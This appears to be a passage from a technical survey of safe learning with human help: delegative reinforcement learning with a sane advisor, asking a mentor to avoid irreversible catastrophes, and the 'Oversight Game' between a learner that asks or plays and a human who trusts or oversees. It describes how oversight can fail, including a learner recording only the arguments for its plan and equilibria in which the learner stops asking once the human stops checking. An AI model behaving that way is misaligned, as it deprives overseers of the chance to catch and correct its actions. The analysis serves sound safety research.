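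The simple version of the causal argument, in which the machine adds $x'$ to its state, works if the hidden factors influence only the present decision, its reward and the next state. If they also influence the present state, older intentions can carry extra information, and state and intention together are no longer Markov. The theorem also ignores the effort of giving advice. An operator who has to state an intention at every step works as hard as one who is in control, which is why Zhang and Bareinboim consider limiting the amount of advice. An operator who notices that the machine always does the opposite of what they say may also start stating the opposite of what they intend.

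### People who change

That last problem applies to nearly all of these models, because they treat the human as a fixed policy. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that people's behaviour often changes when control switches. Someone who has just taken the wheel may drive worse for a few seconds than someone who has been driving for a while. A modeller can allow for this by adding the time since takeover to the state, but ten levels of it would multiply both the number of states and the main term of the regret bound by ten. Since average regret falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, the learner would need about a hundred times as much data for the same guarantee. Slow changes are even harder to handle. If the learner has 1,000 observations of a person driving well and the person then gets worse, the next 100 observations barely move the average.

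The costs are mostly guesses too. The road cost in the driving simulation has an obvious meaning, but the designer makes up the cost of interrupting somebody, and the results can be sensitive to it. In the *Flip-Team* example, raising the operator's takeover cost from 0.35 to 0.7 raises the critical probability from 0.64 to 0.78. For an operator with $p = 0.7$, overriding is sometimes the best choice at the lower cost but never at the higher one.

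Most of these models also put no penalty on keeping a human on standby. The two-layer process applies none while the machine drives, and it assumes the human is fully ready the moment the switching policy calls. This favours long stretches of automatic control with rare calls for help, which is the arrangement people cope with worst, according to the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*. The article, from an institute that works on ethics in international affairs, argues that people supervising largely autonomous systems get bored and distracted, and can't keep supervising for long without the risk rising. The attention model does include a penalty for using the operator's attention, but it leaves out how boredom or tiredness affects the operator's performance, which the paper lists as a limitation.

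Skill may fade in the same way. Suppose that an emergency occurs once every 1,000 steps and that mishandling it reduces the reward by 100. An operator in practice handles 90% of emergencies and one out of practice handles 50%, so the expected loss per 1,000 steps is 10 with practice and 50 without. Staying in practice takes 50 steps of routine driving, at which the human is slightly worse than the machine, losing 0.5 per step or 25 in total. Practice therefore lowers the overall loss from 50 to 35. But a switching policy that treats the human's skill as fixed will never schedule practice, because the machine is the better driver on each of those 50 steps. To schedule it, the model needs a variable for how recently the operator has practised, and somebody has to measure how quickly the skill fades.

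## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

The switching algorithm UCRL2-MC learns how well an agent performs by putting it in control. This is workable because each run is short and the next one starts afresh. A learner that gets only one run may make a mistake during such a trial that it cannot recover from.

The danger comes from *traps*, states that deprive the learner of a fixed share of all its future reward, whatever it does afterwards. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a two-state example. In the first state, action $a$ earns 1 and changes nothing, while action $b$ leads to a second state where every action earns 0 forever. In another possible world, $a$ and $b$ swap roles. If a learner that doesn't know which world it is in picks $a$ first with probability $p$, it loses nearly everything with probability $1-p$ in one world and $p$ in the other, so in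 at least one of them it loses about half or more of the possible reward on average. Adding a third action that does nothing and earns nothing wouldn't solve the problem, because a learner that always chose it would be safe but would never find out which world it was in.

Exploration makes this worse, because Q-learning's convergence proof requires the learner to try every action infinitely often, including $b$. Suppose the learner already rates $a$ higher and explores with probability $1/(2n)$ on its $n$-th step, picking one of the two actions at random when it does. The probability that it has fallen into the trap is 85% by step 1,000 and 97% by step one million. Exploring less often delays the fall but doesn't prevent it, as long as the learner still tries $b$ often enough to satisfy the proof.

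### Assuming that every state can be left again

Most guarantees rely on an assumption that the learner cannot be trapped permanently. One common assumption is that the learner can get from any state to any other, so the worst mistake loses only the reward it could have earned while getting back. If getting back takes 100 steps and each step can earn at most 1, the learner loses about 100, which hardly matters over a million steps. Another common assumption is that somebody resets the learner at the end of each run.

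Changing the standard of comparison is a less obvious way to make the same assumption. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that some definitions of regret compare the learner with the best policy from wherever the learner has ended up. Orseau and Armstrong's test for computable environments makes the same comparison, so a learner stuck in a trap can still pass.

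These assumptions suit board games and simulators, but not a spacecraft or an operating theatre. A self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Engineers can train the learner in simulation first, but a simulator leaves out some of what the real machine will encounter.

Without such an assumption, the learner needs knowledge that it can't safely get by itself. A fallback controller supplies some of it if the designer can work out a recoverable set in advance. Often, though, a person knows what to avoid but couldn't write it down as a formula, and the learner can then ask that person for help.

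### Delegating to an advisor

In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the learner at each step either acts or passes the decision to an external controller, the advisor. An action has the same effect on the environment whether the learner or the advisor takes it, and the learner observes both the advisor's action and its result. The state records what the advisor did on the last step, or that the learner acted alone, so it contains a control state.

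The advisor must meet two conditions in every state. It must never take an action that lowers the reward per step achievable in the long run, so it never enters a trap. It must also take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some number $\epsilon$. Kosoy calls such an advisor "$\epsilon$-sane".

A sane advisor can still be very mediocre. If no action has lasting effects, even an advisor that picks at random is sane. The learner therefore can't do well just by delegating every decision, and has to become better than its advisor.

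The algorithm starts with a finite list of $N$ equally likely hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each describes how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. The algorithm then divides time into intervals.

1. At the start of an interval, the learner draws a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, and adopts the policy that is best if that hypothesis is true.
2. At each step, it looks at the action this policy recommends. It takes the action only if the advisor might also take it under every remaining hypothesis.
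3. Otherwise it delegates.
4. It updates the probabilities after every observation, and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$.

The check in step 2 works because a sane advisor never enters a trap. As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, any action that passes the check is one the real advisor might take, so it is safe.

Suppose the two-state example also has a harmless action that earns 0.5, and that the advisor takes it 90% of the time and the best action 10% of the time. The learner has one hypothesis for each world. Whichever one it draws, it would choose an action that the advisor would never take in the other world, so it delegates. It learns nothing when the advisor takes the harmless action. After ten delegations on average, the advisor takes the best action, which rules out the wrong world. The learner then never needs to ask again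 and earns 1 per step, while the advisor alone would average 0.55.

### The regret bound

Regret here compares the learner with the best possible policy, and Kosoy scales it to lie between 0 and 1, like an average loss per step. Whichever hypothesis is true, it is less than

$$C\left[N^6 \ln N\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+|A|\right)(\bar t+1)\right]^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ measures how costly a non-fatal error can be. The bound requires a discount factor $\gamma$ close enough to 1, and it tends to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The number of delegations over the learner's whole life grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, with high probability. If we call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the horizon, a horizon 16 times as long halves the bound on regret and doubles the number of delegations.

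The bound gets much worse with more hypotheses. It is informative only when it is below 1. With $C = 1$ and $\bar t = 0$, this requires a horizon of about 600 steps in the example with two worlds, and about 30 million steps with ten hypotheses.

The learner can still fall into a trap, because it may discard the true hypothesis after misleading observations. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), which contains an earlier version of the proof, bounds the probability of this by $(N-1)\eta$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses and $\eta$ is the threshold for discarding them. With ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.01, the bound is 9%. But if the learner never discarded anything, one very unlikely hypothesis could make it delegate forever. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the learner safer but less independent, and the threshold has to shrink as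 the horizon grows.

Kosoy notes that the analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and that the algorithm is not "anytime", meaning the designer has to set its parameters in advance for a particular discount factor.

One proof assumes that the learner can reach every state from the starting state. A commenter on the 2017 version suspected that this assumption limits the result to environments without traps, but that seems mistaken. In the two-state example, the learner can reach the trap from the start but cannot get back.

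### What the advisor has to understand

The assumption about the advisor is harder to accept than anything in the algorithm. An advisor can recognize a catastrophic action only if they understand the situation, and the learner may have created one they don't understand. For example, a learner might half build a nuclear reactor and then delegate the next step to somebody who knows nothing about reactors. This person might never have done anything disastrous if left alone, but they are no longer a sane advisor.

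One reply is to have the advisor keep a diary. A careful advisor would explain a complicated plan in it before starting. If the diary is part of the environment, a learner that does only what the advisor might do must also first write an explanation that the advisor could have written. Whoever takes over can then read the explanation.

The learner's diary helps with honest misunderstandings, but the learner could still record only the arguments for a plan. The regret theorem also doesn't include a diary. Without one, the scheme is close to having a cautious person review every action, except that the learner works out which reviews it can skip.

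In 2017, Kosoy called the requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world" and noted that it rules out an important use. If the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe, the theorem can't describe a learner meant to prevent catastrophes that people can't. The same work also covers *corrupt* states, where neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable any more. The learner treats these states as traps, which works if the advisor never enters one from an uncorrupted state and if avoiding them doesn't reduce the reward too much.

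### A mentor and a measure of similarity

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use the list of hypotheses. For each input in a series, their learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ given input $x$ and action $y$. The product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving all $T$ steps, and regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the learner's. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in real life you can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

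When mistakes cannot be undone, the total regret has to tend to zero, whereas ordinary guarantees only require the average regret per step to do so. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps has an error rate of 1%, but if each mistake has a 10% chance of being fatal, its chance of surviving is about 1 in 38,000.

To decide when to ask, the learner relies on an assumption called *local generalization*: what the mentor did for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

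$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably call for the same response. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption can hold only if the distance measure puts the two spots far apart.

Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the learner asks for help in a share of steps that tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1, meaning that in the worst case the mentor is certain to survive but the learner is almost certain not to.

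The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and sets which of two actions is right separately for each, so the learner has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked. Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, the learner asks 1,000 times, and $L$ is 1. No single mistake adds more than a 0.005% chance of catastrophe. But the learner guesses in at least 90% of the sections and is wrong about half the time, so its chance of surviving is about 0.001%. With as many sections as steps, each mistake would add too little risk for the proof to work, and the learner would survive with a probability of at least 61%.

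### When the mentor's policy is learnable

That construction works only if the mentor's choices in one section can't be used to predict its choices in the next. Real mentors are probably more predictable. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. Suppose a mentor opens a valve whenever the pressure is above some cutoff. The class of such policies has a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff opens the valve at a lower pressure and leaves it closed at a higher one. But an adversary who always picked pressures close to the cutoff could keep the learner unsure of the right action. The theorem therefore also requires enough randomness in the inputs that they can't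 concentrate in a tiny region. Without that randomness, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that limits the number of mistakes even such an adversary can force.

The algorithm has two parts. The first limits how many mistakes the learner makes. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, queries the mentor at random moments and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. It proposes an action by drawing a policy according to the weights. The second part limits how dangerous each mistake is. It checks whether the mentor has taken the proposed action for a nearby input, and if not, the learner queries the mentor.

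This is how the query rate and the regret can both fall to zero. The table uses the settings from Plaut and colleagues' 2025 version for one-dimensional inputs. It sets $L$ to 1 and omits other constants and logarithms.

| Planned number of steps | Share of steps with a query | Distance that counts as nearby | Mistakes | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.01 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 million | 1% | 0.0001 | 100 | 1% |
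| 1 trillion | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A learner with a longer run makes more mistakes in total, but each adds less risk because the learner requires closer precedents. This takes extra queries, but only about 100 are needed to cover the whole range at a distance of 0.01, far fewer than the 1,000 random queries.

The learner needs to know the length of the run from the start. Otherwise, it takes the same risks in its first 100 steps however long the run lasts, so its total risk can't tend to zero as runs get longer. Plaut and colleagues suggest removing this requirement with a standard trick, in which the learner plans for a short run and starts again with twice the length whenever the run turns out to be longer. The trick can't preserve the guarantee that total risk tends to zero, because the learner still doesn't know how long the run will last.

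High dimensionality is a bigger problem in practice. In $n$ dimensions, the query rate and the added risk both fall as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. With ten dimensions, a run must be about four million times as long to halve the query rate and the added risk.

### From survival to reward

A learner that only survives may not be very useful. The 2024 work left open whether a learner in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions, no resets and a single attempt can earn nearly as much reward as possible while asking for help less and less often. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues showed that it can earn nearly as much as the mentor, even with infinitely many states, if local generalization also holds for the transition probabilities.

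The algorithm needs no changes. Since it never observes payoffs, it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, and its guarantee holds for every definition at once. So we can count anything that takes the learner to worse states than the mentor's as a catastrophe. If the total added risk is 1%, the learner does as well as the mentor roughly 99% of the time, and at worst loses all of its reward otherwise. Its average regret per step is therefore at most about 1%. In general, regret over $T$ steps is at most $T+1$ times the bound on total added risk.

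This regret compares the learner and the mentor from the same starting state, with each following its own path. In the two-state example, a learner that fell into the trap would accumulate regret at every later step. The guarantee is worthless if the mentor falls into traps. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one.

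The two approaches ask for different things.

| | Kosoy (2019) | Plaut and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner starts with | A finite list of hypotheses, one of them true | A class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a measure of distance between states |
| States | Finitely many | Possibly infinitely many |
| What the helper must do | Avoid all traps and sometimes act optimally | Follow a fixed policy |
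| Standard of comparison | The best policy | The mentor |
| When the learner asks | Some hypothesis leaves open that the advisor would never take the action | The mentor has not taken the action in a nearby state, or at random |
| What the designer must know in advance | The discount factor | The number of steps |

Kosoy's learner can come to outperform a poor advisor, but it needs a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and updating probabilities over a realistic list usually takes too much computation. Plaut and colleagues' learner doesn't need the list, but it has to measure distances without error. Real detectors of unfamiliar situations, like the one for the particle accelerator, are not that accurate. The 2025 algorithm also takes a lot of computation, and its inventors don't consider it ready for practical use.

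The regret bound in Kosoy's paper does not include the number of states, although Plaut and colleagues also write that it grows linearly with that number. The number of states may still affect the bound indirectly, through the loss from non-fatal errors.

Both approaches assume that the helper answers every request immediately, an assumption that failed badly in Scerri and colleagues' office assistant. They also aim to keep requests rare but don't otherwise account for the burden on the helper, including the effort of switching tasks and the limited attention that make people reluctant to answer.

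### The oversight game

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) penalise the learner for asking and give the human a choice as well. A fixed, trained policy proposes an action at each step. The learner chooses to *play* (act on the proposal) or *ask*. At the same time, without knowing the learner's choice, the human chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. If the learner asks and the human oversees, the human can substitute another action or switch the system off. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

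The human therefore can't override a learner that plays, so safety depends entirely on whether the learner asks. Overman and Bayati chose this restriction to model situations where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which more autonomy for the learner doesn't harm the human. It has two parts. The first is that the game is a *Markov potential game*. This means that there is a single function $\Phi$ such that whenever one player changes policy alone, that player's own value changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$. Each value then splits into $\Phi$ and a remainder that depends only on the other player:

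$$V^{\text{learner}} = \Phi + U^{\text{learner}}(\pi_{\text{human}}), \qquad V^{\text{human}} = \Phi + U^{\text{human}}(\pi_{\text{learner}}).$$

The second part, the *ask-burden assumption*, is that the human's remainder, $U^{\text{human}}$, doesn't fall when the learner switches from asking to playing in some state. If both parts hold and such a switch doesn't lower the learner's value, it doesn't lower the human's value either. This is because, with the human's policy fixed, the learner's remainder stays the same, so $\Phi$ can't have fallen. The human's value changes by the change in $\Phi$ plus the change in the human's remainder, and neither is negative.

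The theorem needs both parts, though the paper's abstract mentions only the first. Suppose that acting alone raises $\Phi$ by 1, and that being asked is itself worth 3 to the operator, perhaps because it keeps them in practice. If the learner doesn't ask, it gains 1 and the operator loses 2.

Giving the learner and the human the same reward is the simplest way to satisfy both parts, but the theorem is then trivially true because their values are identical. Overman and Bayati also describe a version where the human can only switch the system off. This version assumes that the human values letting the proposed action go ahead at least as much as the learner does. That assumption excludes the most worrying case, where the learner would take an action that the human would stop.

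If the condition holds only approximately, so does the guarantee. If the two values never differ by more than $\delta$, the human is sure to gain from the learner's autonomy only when the learner gains more than $2\delta$. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most $\kappa$ per step, a switch that benefits the learner can cost the human up to

$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a $\kappa$ of 0.125, that is 50, the same as the penalty for a safety violation in one of the paper's experiments.

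Even identical rewards don't guarantee safety. A second theorem shows that if any safe pair of policies exists, there is one that needs the least oversight, and neither player can improve on it alone without giving up safety. But unsafe equilibria can also exist. In a dangerous state, if the learner always plays and the human always trusts, overseeing takes effort and achieves nothing, and asking achieves nothing either. Neither player has a reason to change alone, much like the operator and machine in the takeover games who each wait for the other to propose a handover. If a violation is otherwise certain and carries a penalty of 50, and asking carries a penalty of 0.1, the learner has a reason to ask as soon as the human oversees more than one time in 500. Players who begin by choosing at random are therefore likely to find the safe equilibrium, but if the human has stopped checking altogether,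 the learner may never ask again.

In the experiments, both players started out close to random. The first experiment used a grid where lava had appeared on the policy's usual route after training. The simulated human could only substitute a random move that avoided the lava. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and both players settled on intervening in about 28% of steps.

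The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks for software assistants, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and language models played both the learner and the human. On average, the learner ended up asking in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones, and the human oversaw in 99.8% of risky states and 2.7% of safe ones. The tasks guaranteed a safe next step in a risky state whenever the learner asked and the human oversaw, so the result shows that the players can learn to coordinate, but not how well a real person would catch mistakes.

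The players also learned which states were risky by being penalized for violations during training. That is acceptable in a simulation, but a real trap would have ended the training at the first violation.
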